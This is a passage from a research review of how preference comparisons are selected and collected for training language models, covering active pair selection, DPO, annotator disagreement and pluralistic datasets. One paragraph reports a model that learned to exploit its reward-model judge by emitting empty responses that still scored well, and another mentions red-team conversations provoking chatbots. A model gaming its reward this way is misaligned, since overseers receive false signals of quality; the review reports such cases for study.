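Exact cancellation requires a symmetrical situation like this one. In less symmetrical cases, a priority may have some effect on the answers, but the learner can misread it. If someone wants Ann to receive 55 percent of the goods and Ben 45 percent, the closest option with two goods is one each. But giving both to Ben would be slightly worse than giving both to Ann, so the person slightly favors Ann in each separate question. A learner that treats the questions as unrelated would again give her everything.

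The result also depends on how people think about the decisions they aren't asked about. An egalitarian who assumes that Ben usually loses out would favor him. That choice would give the learner some evidence of a concern for equality, though the learner might infer a preference for Ben instead. Psychologists would need to study what people actually assume.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words before interpreting their choices. This could prevent the mistake about the 55 percent share, but it can't recover the weight of a priority that cancels out completely. The learner can recover that weight only by asking about several decisions together. Asking "one each, or both to Ann?" would immediately reveal the egalitarian.

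The same limitation could affect language models, since annotators usually judge one prompt at a time. Someone who wants a model to treat two political parties alike may find both responses to a question about one party acceptable. They would notice a bias only by comparing those responses with the model's answers to the same question about the other party.

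## Training experiments: selecting comparisons for language models

A developer who trains a language model on comparisons can also choose which questions to ask. Paying someone to judge a response costs more than generating one, so it makes sense to generate many responses and ask only about the most useful pairs. But the learners in the simulations were trying to estimate a person's weights, whereas a developer usually wants a model that gives good answers.

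Three experiments from 2026 tested how much the choice of pairs matters for language models, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a learner that selected the pairs it was least sure of did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as ordinary training did with 200,000. In another, uncertain pairs trained a model less well than random pairs did, and pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better. The third found no consistent advantage over random pairs. In all three, AI models labeled the pairs in place of human annotators.

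### A tenfold saving in labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways of training Gemma, a Google language model, in a version with about nine billion parameters:

- Offline: the original model writes all the responses. The researchers collect labels on random pairs, train a reward model on them, and then train the language model.
- Periodic: after every 25,600 labels, the researchers train both models again, and the new language model writes the next responses.
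- Online: both models change a little after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 responses, and the annotator compares two of them at random.
- Information-directed: the same as online, except that the learner picks the pair with the highest model uncertainty. It measures this by how much 100 small networks attached to the reward model disagree about which response will win.

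The annotator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability with the logistic formula, and used that probability to pick the winner at random. It also judged how often each trained version of Gemma beat the original.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method did as well as the offline method did with 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels overstates the effect of choosing the pairs, because it also includes the gain from updating the models online. The fair test of selection is to compare the online and information-directed methods, which differ in little else. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online updating and pair selection both bring large gains.

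Online updating probably helps because the labels stay relevant. In offline training, every label concerns responses that the original model wrote, including mistakes that the improved model no longer makes. With earlier online methods, however, the language model improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for each response.

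They also predict that their method will need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. For each method they fitted a curve to the share of contests it won against the original model:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants that differ between methods. The tenfold saving was measured, but the 1,000-fold saving is a prediction that depends on a small difference between two fitted curves. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the prediction extends the new method's curve to five times that many labels and the offline curve to 5,000 times as many. The two savings imply that each time the new method doubles its labels, the offline method must multiply its own by about 4.5 to keep up. If the true multiple were 4, the saving at a million labels would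 be about 500-fold.

Asghari and colleagues give examples of the pairs their method seeks and avoids. One prompt asked whether a comment about the water in fruit and vegetables was positive or negative. The least informative pair was two ways of answering "positive", and the most informative pair was "positive" and "neutral". The second pair is clearly more useful for training, but like the question about the South African president, it would reveal very little about how anyone weighs their values.

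### Pairs with a wide gap in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied set of responses. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each wrote a response. Another language model rated responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions, and the response with the higher average rating in each pair counted as preferred. Melikidze and colleagues built a dataset with each of nine selection methods. On each dataset, they trained a language model with eight billion parameters by DPO and a separate reward model.

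The table shows seven of the methods. The finished language model's score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's score comes from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Both run from 0 to 1, and the starting scores were 0.506 and 0.290, respectively.

| Method | Pairs it picks | Gain of the finished model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small model from one family, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |
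| DRTS | One response that is probably good and one that is probably bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap in quality that seems plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of the 30, after the judge has rated them all | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| DTS | Two responses that are both probably good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the highest model uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |

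Melikidze and colleagues developed two methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, that select pairs with wide gaps in predicted quality. Both improved the finished model more than two and a half times as much as random pairs did. InfoMax, which selects pairs for uncertainty alone, regardless of predicted quality, improved it about a third as much as random pairs did.

The order is different for reward models. InfoMax moves ahead of random pairs, but only by 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues require to treat a difference as real. DeltaUCB comes first, and DeltaQwen drops from first place to last. DeltaQwen's pairs always come from the same two models, which may be too narrow a sample for a reward model that has to judge many kinds of response.

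Wide-gap pairs also reduced the number of labels needed. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of them did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000. The advantage for language models also appeared on three other sets of prompts, and the two methods remained among the best under two alternatives to DPO. Random pairs also did well with those alternatives, but only in large numbers.

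Two of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, account for most of the advantage over random pairs (84 percent for DRTS and 96 percent for DeltaUCB). AlpacaEval 2 is meant to measure how much people would like a model's answers. DeltaUCB was no better than random pairs at teaching the model to follow precise instructions. Wide gaps seem to make responses much more likable but improve other skills only modestly.

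### Why a predictable comparison can still train a model

The model can learn from the contrast between the two responses even when no one doubted the label. These results are surprising if we think of training as a way to learn about the annotator, since lopsided comparisons reveal very little about how anyone weighs different considerations.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that the difference in quality between two responses can be enough to improve a model, even if the model already writes better responses than both. They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response. Their starting model used 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while training it by DPO to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81. Reversing the preference lowered the average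 to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

The same approach worked for general quality. Geng and colleagues paired responses from a model with three billion parameters with responses from one half that size, and always treated the larger model's response as the better one. A model with eight billion parameters trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, a leading open model, on 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's developers had used much stronger models to write the responses and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings to label them. The gap in quality between the two responses mattered most, as long as the preferred response was not much worse than what the starting model could write.

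The DPO formula helps explain this. Each label pushes the language model toward the preferred response and away from the other one, with a strength proportional to

1 − (the probability that the model already implies for this label)

At the start of training, the model implies a probability of 50 percent for every pair, so every label pushes equally hard. Let p be the share of annotators who would prefer the first response. Labels for the first response then push one way with probability p and labels for the second push the other way with probability 1 − p. The average push toward the first response is proportional to

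½p − ½(1 − p) = p − ½

The average push from a pair equals its preference margin, p − 0.5, where p is the probability that the favored response is chosen. On an exact tie, the pushes cancel. The average push is 0.1 on a 60–40 pair and 0.49 on a 99–1 pair, almost five times as strong. Fisher information, p(1 − p), is higher for the 60–40 pair, at 0.24 compared with about 0.01. Wide gaps are therefore better for moving a model in a known direction, even though close calls are better for measuring how much someone cares. The size of the push also depends on how much the two responses differ, but this reversal is enough to explain how the theory of close calls could be consistent with the success of wide gaps.

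Melikidze and colleagues give a similar explanation. They say that pairs of answers with a large gap in quality provide a less noisy signal than pairs of strong answers, which DTS often produced.

The experiment with headings also shows the weakness of wide gaps between the responses in a pair. By the end of training, the model was turning nearly every word into a heading, but a person who prefers three headings to two doesn't necessarily want 81. To find that person's limit, a developer would have to ask about longer and longer lists of headings until the person was undecided. Pairs in which one response is clearly better in every way won't show a developer how to balance a trade-off, such as how much caution to accept in exchange for a direct answer.

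### Random pairs from the model's own responses

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of selecting comparisons in online DPO. In online DPO, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the model is trained on those judgments before it writes more. The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The judges were three reward models of different quality and three versions of GPT-5.

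Oh and colleagues select comparisons in two stages. They call the method uncertainty-based, though only the first stage selects for uncertainty, by picking the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable. The second stage picks, from the responses to those prompts, the pairs with the largest gap in the reward that the language model itself implies.

This method had no consistent advantage over random selection. In tests of harmlessness, each method had the higher average win rate in six of the 12 combinations of model and judge. In tests of general instructions, random pairs did better in six of nine combinations. With the full version of GPT-5 as judge, the largest model beat its starting version 54.7 percent of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0 percent after training on selected ones.

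Selection also lengthened each cycle of choosing pairs, labeling them and updating the model, from nine seconds with random pairs to 181 seconds. The extra time could still be worthwhile if selection reduced the number of expensive human labels needed, but it did not reliably do so in these tests.

In some runs the model learned to exploit the judge. One small model, trained for harmlessness, went from responses of about 206 characters to empty responses on all 16 test prompts. Its reward model still rated it above the starting version more than 70 percent of the time. Selecting pairs seemed to help this model. Its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points over three runs with random pairs, but did not fall with selected pairs. But in a test on general instructions, another model lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. One collapsed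 run out of three is enough to produce averages like these, so it is hard to say whether selection makes training more stable.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, two sources of prompts, and models with at most 7 billion parameters. They point out that larger models might behave differently. Their results are good evidence that a sophisticated method won't necessarily beat random pairs, but they don't show that all selection is useless.

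### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably what the labels train. In Asghari and colleagues' system, the annotator's answers train only the reward model, which can then score responses that no annotator has seen. The language model then learns from the reward model's scores. The system sends the annotator uncertain pairs, but for each comparison it gets back, it trains the language model on about four pairs, three of them chosen because their predicted rewards are far apart.

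Under DPO, by contrast, the language model trains directly on the pairs that annotators compare. This would explain why uncertain pairs worked well for Asghari and colleagues, and why Melikidze and colleagues' uncertain pairs worked reasonably well for training a reward model but badly for training language models.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) also found that selecting comparisons helped a reward model. With 1,400 comparisons, the best method predicted preferences with 59.7 percent accuracy, compared with 56.1 percent for random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 percent. This evidence is weaker because the language model was tiny (70 million parameters) and the larger test was run only once. Accuracy for random pairs also fell with more data, which suggests that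 chance noticeably affected the results.

The choice of responses matters too. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models ranging from weak to strong, so some responses were nearly always much better than others. Oh and colleagues had only the responses of one small model, which probably differed much less in quality. They suggest that these responses were already so relevant to the model's current behavior that any pair was useful. Asghari and colleagues also took their 16 responses from a single model, but they used a reward model to find the best and worst.

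The experiments also had different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues compared selection with random pairs from online training. Their baseline was therefore closer to Asghari and colleagues' online method, which benefited from updating before any selection took place. An experiment with a stronger baseline will find a smaller gain even if the selection method is equally good.

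Finally, "uncertainty" can refer to quite different scores. Suppose that a learner has estimated the utility gap between the responses in three pairs, with some margin of error:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible chance that the first response wins | Score that would select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known near-tie | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 48–57% | Closest to a tie |
| Unclear winner | 0.5 ± 2 | 18–92% | Highest model uncertainty |
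| Clear winner | 4 ± 1 | 95–99% | Widest gap |

InfoMax would choose the second pair, as would Asghari and colleagues' method. DeltaUCB would choose the third pair, as would the second stage of Oh and colleagues' method.

DeltaUCB and Oh and colleagues' method both look for wide gaps. DeltaUCB estimates them with a separate reward model trained on the judge's labels, while Oh and colleagues use the preferences implied by the language model itself. If the language model already gives the preferred response a 98 percent chance of winning and the judge agrees, the label's weight in the training update is only 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a pair in which the model gives each response an equal chance. This may be one reason why the model learned so little from Oh and colleagues' selected pairs, although they did not test it.

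### What theory recommends

Current theory also gives different advice for reward models and finished models. For reward models, Zhao and Jun recommend asking about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. The simpler of their two methods scores each pair as

margin of error − size of the estimated gap

The three pairs in the table score 0.1, 1.5 and −3, so the learner would ask about the unclear winner.

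In one simulation, a method that always queried the pair closest to a tie did much worse than every other method, including random selection. The simulation had 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all differed in the same way. The method kept querying the hard pairs and left many of the easy pairs uncertain. Closeness to a tie is therefore a poor guide on its own, for much the same reason that D-optimal design rewards variety.

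Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study the finished model instead. They ask how far a model trained by DPO will fall short of the best possible one when the developer has to choose all the pairs before seeing any labels. They prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall is proportional to

(1/n) · tr(I · Σ⁻¹)

where n is the number of labels and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Σ measures how much the chosen pairs differ in each respect, and I measures how much damage an error in each respect does to the finished model.

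Suppose that responses differ only in accuracy and tone, and that each pair tests one of the two. An error in the weight on accuracy does nine times as much damage as an equal error in the weight on tone. If a share s of the pairs tests accuracy, the shortfall is proportional to

(9/s + 1/(1 − s)) / n

If the pairs are split evenly, the expression in parentheses equals 20. It falls to its minimum of 16 when three-quarters of the pairs test accuracy, so that split needs 20 percent fewer labels for the same result. D-optimal design would give the even split, because its criterion does not depend on how the weights will be used.

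Han and colleagues' formula has no term for how close two responses are in utility. They assume that utility gaps are bounded, so closeness can change their result only by a constant factor. In practice that factor could be large, because very lopsided choices carry so little information. Under their theory, useful pairs differ substantially in the respects that matter, and near-duplicates are almost useless. Pairs with a wide utility gap often differ in this way, but so would two equally good responses with very different strengths.

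Calculating the ideal set of pairs requires already knowing the best model, so Han and colleagues use the starting model instead. In simulations this worked almost as well as using the best model. Comparing the responses the starting model was most likely to write worked poorly. They also trained GPT-2, an old, fairly small language model, to write positive film reviews. GPT-2 did better when their method chose which 175 of 1,000 prompts to label, and also when the method chose which two of eight responses to compare for each prompt.

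Neither theory fully explains Melikidze and colleagues' results. Both assume people choose according to the logistic model, and Han and colleagues' result applies only once there are enough labels to bring the estimates close to their true values. The advantage of wide gaps may be greatest earlier, when the model still has to change a lot. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the finished language model. DeltaQwen produced the best finished model but the worst reward model, so improving the reward model may not improve the finished model.

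### Stand-ins and human annotators

Using AI models as annotators lets researchers collect hundreds of thousands of labels and repeat an experiment under identical conditions, but it also removes most of what makes people hard to learn from. Asghari and colleagues' annotator had a single fixed set of preferences, and its errors followed exactly the logistic formula that the learner assumed. Melikidze and colleagues' judge rated each response separately, so its preferences could not form a contradictory cycle. Neither experiment included fatigue, changes of mind or disagreement between annotators.

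The three experiments are therefore evidence about how efficiently a language model can learn to produce responses that a particular judge prefers, but they provide little evidence about whether selected comparisons reveal what people value. The methods might also rank differently with real annotators. If people answer hard trade-offs less consistently, as Shubatt and Yang found, the pairs that a learner is most uncertain about could have the least reliable labels. Pairs with wide gaps would be affected less, because people rarely label them wrongly.

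Zhao and Jun tested selection on an Anthropic dataset in which people had already chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. They hid these choices and revealed each one only when its comparison was selected. Over 50 runs, their method predicted the remaining choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. It also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, according to two other reward models, but its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers trained only a weighted sum on top of a fixed language model, so these results apply to a simple kind of reward model.

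Han and colleagues used the same human labels to train a finished model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model won more often when their method chose half of the 160,800 comparisons for training than when the half was chosen arbitrarily. GPT-4.1, rather than people, judged the winners.

Labels from a crowd may cause additional problems. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a method for learning rewards in robot control and similar tasks. It tests the method mainly with artificial labels, but also reports a test with labels from many people. The paper suggests that such labels may mix several patterns of preference that its algorithms have trouble capturing, and it limits its main claim to a single annotator. Choosing the right person to ask might help. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select both the questions and the annotators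 whose expertise should be most useful.

Stored labels can't show how people would react to a questionnaire made up mostly of difficult questions. The answers already exist, so they are equally reliable whether the learner selects ten hard comparisons in a row or mixes them with easy ones. To test people's reactions, researchers would have to randomly assign real annotators to label either selected or random pairs, repeat some questions to measure noise, and have other people judge the finished models.

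## Data collection where people disagree or values conflict

Each AI judge in the training experiments had a single set of preferences, but human annotators often disagree. Several research teams have deliberately collected data where they expected disagreement. Disagreement can show where people's values differ, but people with identical values also disagree, for instance when they read a question differently.

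### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two preference datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. They counted 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 as disputed, meaning that annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

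| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste: length | 38% | 44% |
| Taste: format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste: writing style | 14% | 22% |
| Taste: technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

When a task is unclear, annotators can disagree without differing in taste or values. For the task "Pretend you are a postgresql server," one response described such a server and the other began to act as one, so annotators could prefer different responses because they read the task differently. Errors in a response also cause disagreement when some annotators miss them or consider them less serious than others do.

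Disputes over safety, such as whether a model should describe acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, are the most likely to come from differing values. They make up about 6 percent of all MultiPref pairs (16 percent of the 39 percent), and the HelpSteer2 sample had none. The prompts probably explain much of this gap, since some of MultiPref's come from a dataset about harmful requests. Even in MultiPref, annotators disagreed about which of two refusals was better four times as often as they disagreed about a refusal and an answer. When both responses were refusals, annotators may have agreed that the model should refuse and differed only on how.

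Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. But they inferred the causes by reading the responses, and a plausible reason to disagree may not be the one the annotators had. When three of the researchers labeled the same pairs, they agreed only moderately about the causes.

*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic online comments, had annotators explain their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72 percent on every question. Most remaining disputes came from different interpretations of the comment. Missing data can look like disagreement too. In a dataset that *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) examines,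 a substantial part of the apparent disagreement came from one annotator who had left most items unlabeled.

### What a 50–50 split can mean

Suppose 100 annotators compare a blunt response with a gentle one, and 50 choose each. They might all be torn, or half might be certain that the blunt one is better and half certain that the gentle one is. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a single anonymous answer from each person can't distinguish such cases, however many people answer. Asking the same people again can distinguish them, and so can letting people decline to choose.

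| Situation | First answers | People who change their answer when asked again | People who choose "undecided" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn and guesses | 50–50 | about 50 | 100 |
| Everyone has a view, but it changes with their mood | 50–50 | about 50 | 0 |
| Two groups are each certain | 50–50 | 0 | 0 |

Real cases usually fall somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that a particular person chooses the blunt response. If their answers are independent, two of them will differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Averaging this over everyone and comparing it with the disagreement between two randomly chosen people gives

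chance that two people disagree − chance that one person contradicts themselves = 2 × the variance of q

If half the annotators choose the blunt response 80 percent of the time and the other half choose it 20 percent of the time, two annotators picked at random will disagree 50 percent of the time, and one annotator asked twice will give different answers 32 percent of the time. The other 18 points of disagreement come from lasting differences between annotators.

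The same calculation works for the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues repeated. On their most evenly divided pair, 53 percent of answers favored one patient, and people gave their usual answer 86 percent of the time. Two people would therefore disagree about 50 percent of the time, and one person asked twice would give different answers about 24 percent of the time. Roughly half of the disagreement seems to have come from lasting differences between people.

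Lasting differences in people's answers don't necessarily reflect different values, since someone who always prefers short responses will also answer consistently. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look firmer than they are.

When nobody has answered the same question twice, group data can help distinguish real disagreement from guessing. If 90 percent of one group choose the blunt response and 90 percent of another choose the gentle one, most of these people can't be guessing. Finding no difference between groups is weaker evidence of guessing, because both sides may have a similar mix of ages, genders and countries. Annotators' behavior may also help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, which suggests that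 some disagreement comes from indecision.

With only a few annotators, mistakes alone can produce many disagreements. If three annotators share the same view but each gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, they will split two to one on 27 percent of items. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies hate-speech labels from three annotators per post, acknowledges that it can't separate real differences in views from such mistakes.

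### Many raters, and topics that divide people

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more ratings per item than the usual three to five. In each conversation, a person tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. In one part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. In the other, each of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

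In the smaller part, the raters' majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34 percent of conversations. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30 percent, and only the majority did in 4 percent. Random mistakes would tend to go in both directions, so the raters probably had a higher threshold for calling something unsafe, or knew less about the risks. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design. Since everyone rated the same conversations, researchers can at least check whether some people are consistently stricter.

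DICES raters judged conversations that the researchers had selected. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let participants choose their own topics and rate responses from 21 language models. They asked each person to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. The controversial conversations often concerned abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while the unguided ones were more often about recipes or travel.

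Even when participants happened to ask the same question, they differed in which responses they preferred. For example, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants asked whether God exists. The ranking of the models also changed with the raters. One model dropped four places when only Americans' ratings counted, and another rose seven places when only Africans' ratings did. But the rankings were unstable in random samples of 100 people, and the groups had discussed different topics, so not all of these shifts reflect values.

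No model won a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model won 45 percent of the time against three random competitors, compared with 25 percent by chance. This is weaker evidence of differing values than it may seem, because four similar responses would split the vote even among people who wanted the same thing.

### Responses that differ enough to reveal values

Someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" may want comfort that draws on their faith or may prefer a secular reply. If all the responses on offer are secular, their choice can't show which they wanted, just as the choice between two jobs equally far from the parent couldn't show how much distance mattered.

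Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this is a common problem. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday prompts and responses that they had selected to reflect different values. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People in every country were spread widely across both scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses were secular and favored self-expression, a range that covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. (The main analysis leaves out cases in which people chose an ordinary response from the language model Llama, so it may overstate how far apart people are.)

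Developers usually generate each candidate response independently. If a model has a 4 percent chance of writing a traditional response each time, a set of four will include at least one only 15 percent of the time:

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15

That matches the average Zhang, Milli and colleagues found for traditional values. At this rate, a developer would need about 22 responses to have a 60 percent chance of including one that reflects traditional values. Using several models helps little if they all favor the same values, and making a model's word choices more random doesn't reliably make its values more varied.

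To address this, the researchers asked one model for four responses at once and told it that the responses should represent diverse values. The model can then make each response different from the others. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of that kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a response that emphasized security rose from 30 to 53 percent.

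To test whether this helps training, the researchers generated new responses to PRISM's prompts, had an AI judge pick whichever better reflected a given value, and trained language models on the judge's choices. Models trained on choices between ordinary responses reflected that value better than their starting versions only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Models trained on choices between contrasting responses did so around 70 to 90 percent of the time. Contrasting responses from one model also worked much better than PRISM's original responses from 21 models. The judge always applied a single value, so the experiment shows that contrast makes a preference possible to learn but doesn't show how clearly real annotators would express it.

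Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. The typical annotator answered 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn one person's preferences. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset also helps show how people differ. Responses that a model has written to represent diverse values may still differ in several ways at once, so it can be unclear which difference mattered to the annotator. Annotators explained 44 percent of their choices, which should help clarify this.

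### Dilemmas written for the purpose

Researchers can also ask questions that force people to choose between conflicting values. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. People from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. They generally preferred to spare the young over the old, but this preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. The choices were hypothetical, few participants will ever face a similar one, and the sample included only people who happened to visit the website.

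*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) presents 1,360 everyday conflicts, such as whether to eat a dish you dislike because a friend worked hard to prepare it. GPT-4 wrote both the dilemmas and the lists of values on each side, in this case care for the friend and honesty. The dataset records only language models' choices. People mainly checked whether the dilemmas resembled real ones from Reddit. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) later asked three annotators what they would do in 100 adapted versions, but three people are far too few to show how humans differ.

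The choices may not even describe the models' values well. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values implied by models' short answers to these dilemmas with the values the models put first when they argued at length, and found only a weak correlation.

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Value Conflict Dilemma dataset, which has 4,652 items. Each item describes a situation and offers options that each fit one of two opposing preferences, such as seeking or avoiding risk. The researchers assign a model one of the preferences and check whether it chooses accordingly. A high score shows that the model can follow either preference, but doesn't show how many people hold each one.

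In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 15 language models 307 dilemmas, first with two options and then with two more added, one of them a compromise. The compromise was often more popular than either original option. Someone who has to choose between honesty and kindness may appear to rank one above the other when they would prefer to be honest in a kind way.

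### Testing written rules with conflicts

AI companies also write rules for how their models should behave, and requests that set two values against each other can expose gaps in those rules. To look for such gaps, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had AI models write more than 300,000 of these requests. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The model has to choose between doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice.

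Twelve models from four companies responded to each request. Another model scored every response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by how much the scores varied. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules, using a majority vote of three AI judges. The judges found a problem with all five responses for 1.1 percent of a random sample of the requests, compared with 5.1 percent of requests where the models strongly disagreed. Varied responses should make it more likely that at least one follows the rules, so if all of them fail, the rules may contradict each other. In one example, refusing a request violated the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it risked violating the rules on safety.

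In other cases, the rules were too vague to separate better responses from worse ones. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, every OpenAI model refused. Some suggested safer alternatives and others offered nothing, but the judges considered all the responses compliant.

Disagreement between models is only a rough guide to such gaps. Even when the OpenAI models strongly disagreed, at least one of their responses passed about 95 percent of the time. The judges agreed on only about 70 percent of responses, so some apparent violations may be judging errors. The models' disagreements also show where training or rules leave room for different behavior, which may not be where people's values differ.

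### Keeping disagreement or averaging it away

Developers often reduce several annotators' answers to a majority label before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way were about as confident on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on every individual answer did not solve the problem. A model that predicts both an average reward and how much people's opinions vary worked better. On MultiPref, it predicted preferences as accurately as the standard model and was better at identifying disputed pairs. It scored 0.62 to the standard model's 0.46, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it would still miss many disputes.

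In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose using several reward models with different preferences. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if the share of models that prefer one response to another matches the share of people who do. If 70 percent of people prefer the gentler of two responses, seven of ten equally weighted models should too.

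A small set can come close. Suppose each of k reward models copies the preferences of one randomly chosen person. If a share p of people prefer a response, the expected squared error in the models' share is

p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k)

With 25 models, the typical error is at most ten percentage points. Developers could use such a set to show users several answers, match each user with a suitable model, or vary the answers in proportion to people's preferences.

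Averaging is also defensible, because many products have to give a single answer and an average of many people's judgments contains less noise than any one person's. Keeping every minority view could also preserve mistakes or harmful opinions. Halpern and colleagues address this last concern by proving that developers can remove the most extreme reward models without losing much calibration. But they define "extreme" by how often a model disagrees with the population, so this could also remove a minority view that is right.

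Noise is a harder problem for their approach. If everyone is torn between the blunt and gentle responses, a calibrated set will contain some models that rank the blunt one higher and some that rank the gentle one higher, though no one firmly prefers either. The set also doesn't reveal which views go together. If people split evenly between blunt and gentle responses, and also between long and short ones, we can't tell from these splits whether the people who like blunt responses also like short ones. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different populations can produce the same shares, and aim only to match the shares.

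Majority votes do not reliably remove noise when there are few annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts who judged each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. For about half the pairs, the expert "majority" therefore depended on a tie-breaking rule.

Researchers studying how people differ need the individual answers, each labeled with a code for the annotator, even if an average is good enough for training. The overall shares don't show whether the same people disagree each time. Researchers also need the code to learn one person's trade-offs.

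### When conflicts are overrepresented

A dataset full of conflicts can misrepresent what people prefer in real use. Suppose conflicts between values make up 2 percent of real requests but half of a preference dataset, and people prefer a cautious response in 80 percent of the conflicts and 30 percent of the ordinary requests. People would then prefer caution in 55 percent of the dataset but only 31 percent of real requests. A reward model trained on this dataset may learn when people want caution if it can distinguish the two kinds of request, but otherwise it will favor caution everywhere.

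If developers know the real proportions, they can correct the average by weighting each conflict by 0.04 and each ordinary request by 1.96. They don't need this correction to estimate how much someone values caution in a conflict, provided their model of how people choose is right. The extra conflicts make that estimate more precise.

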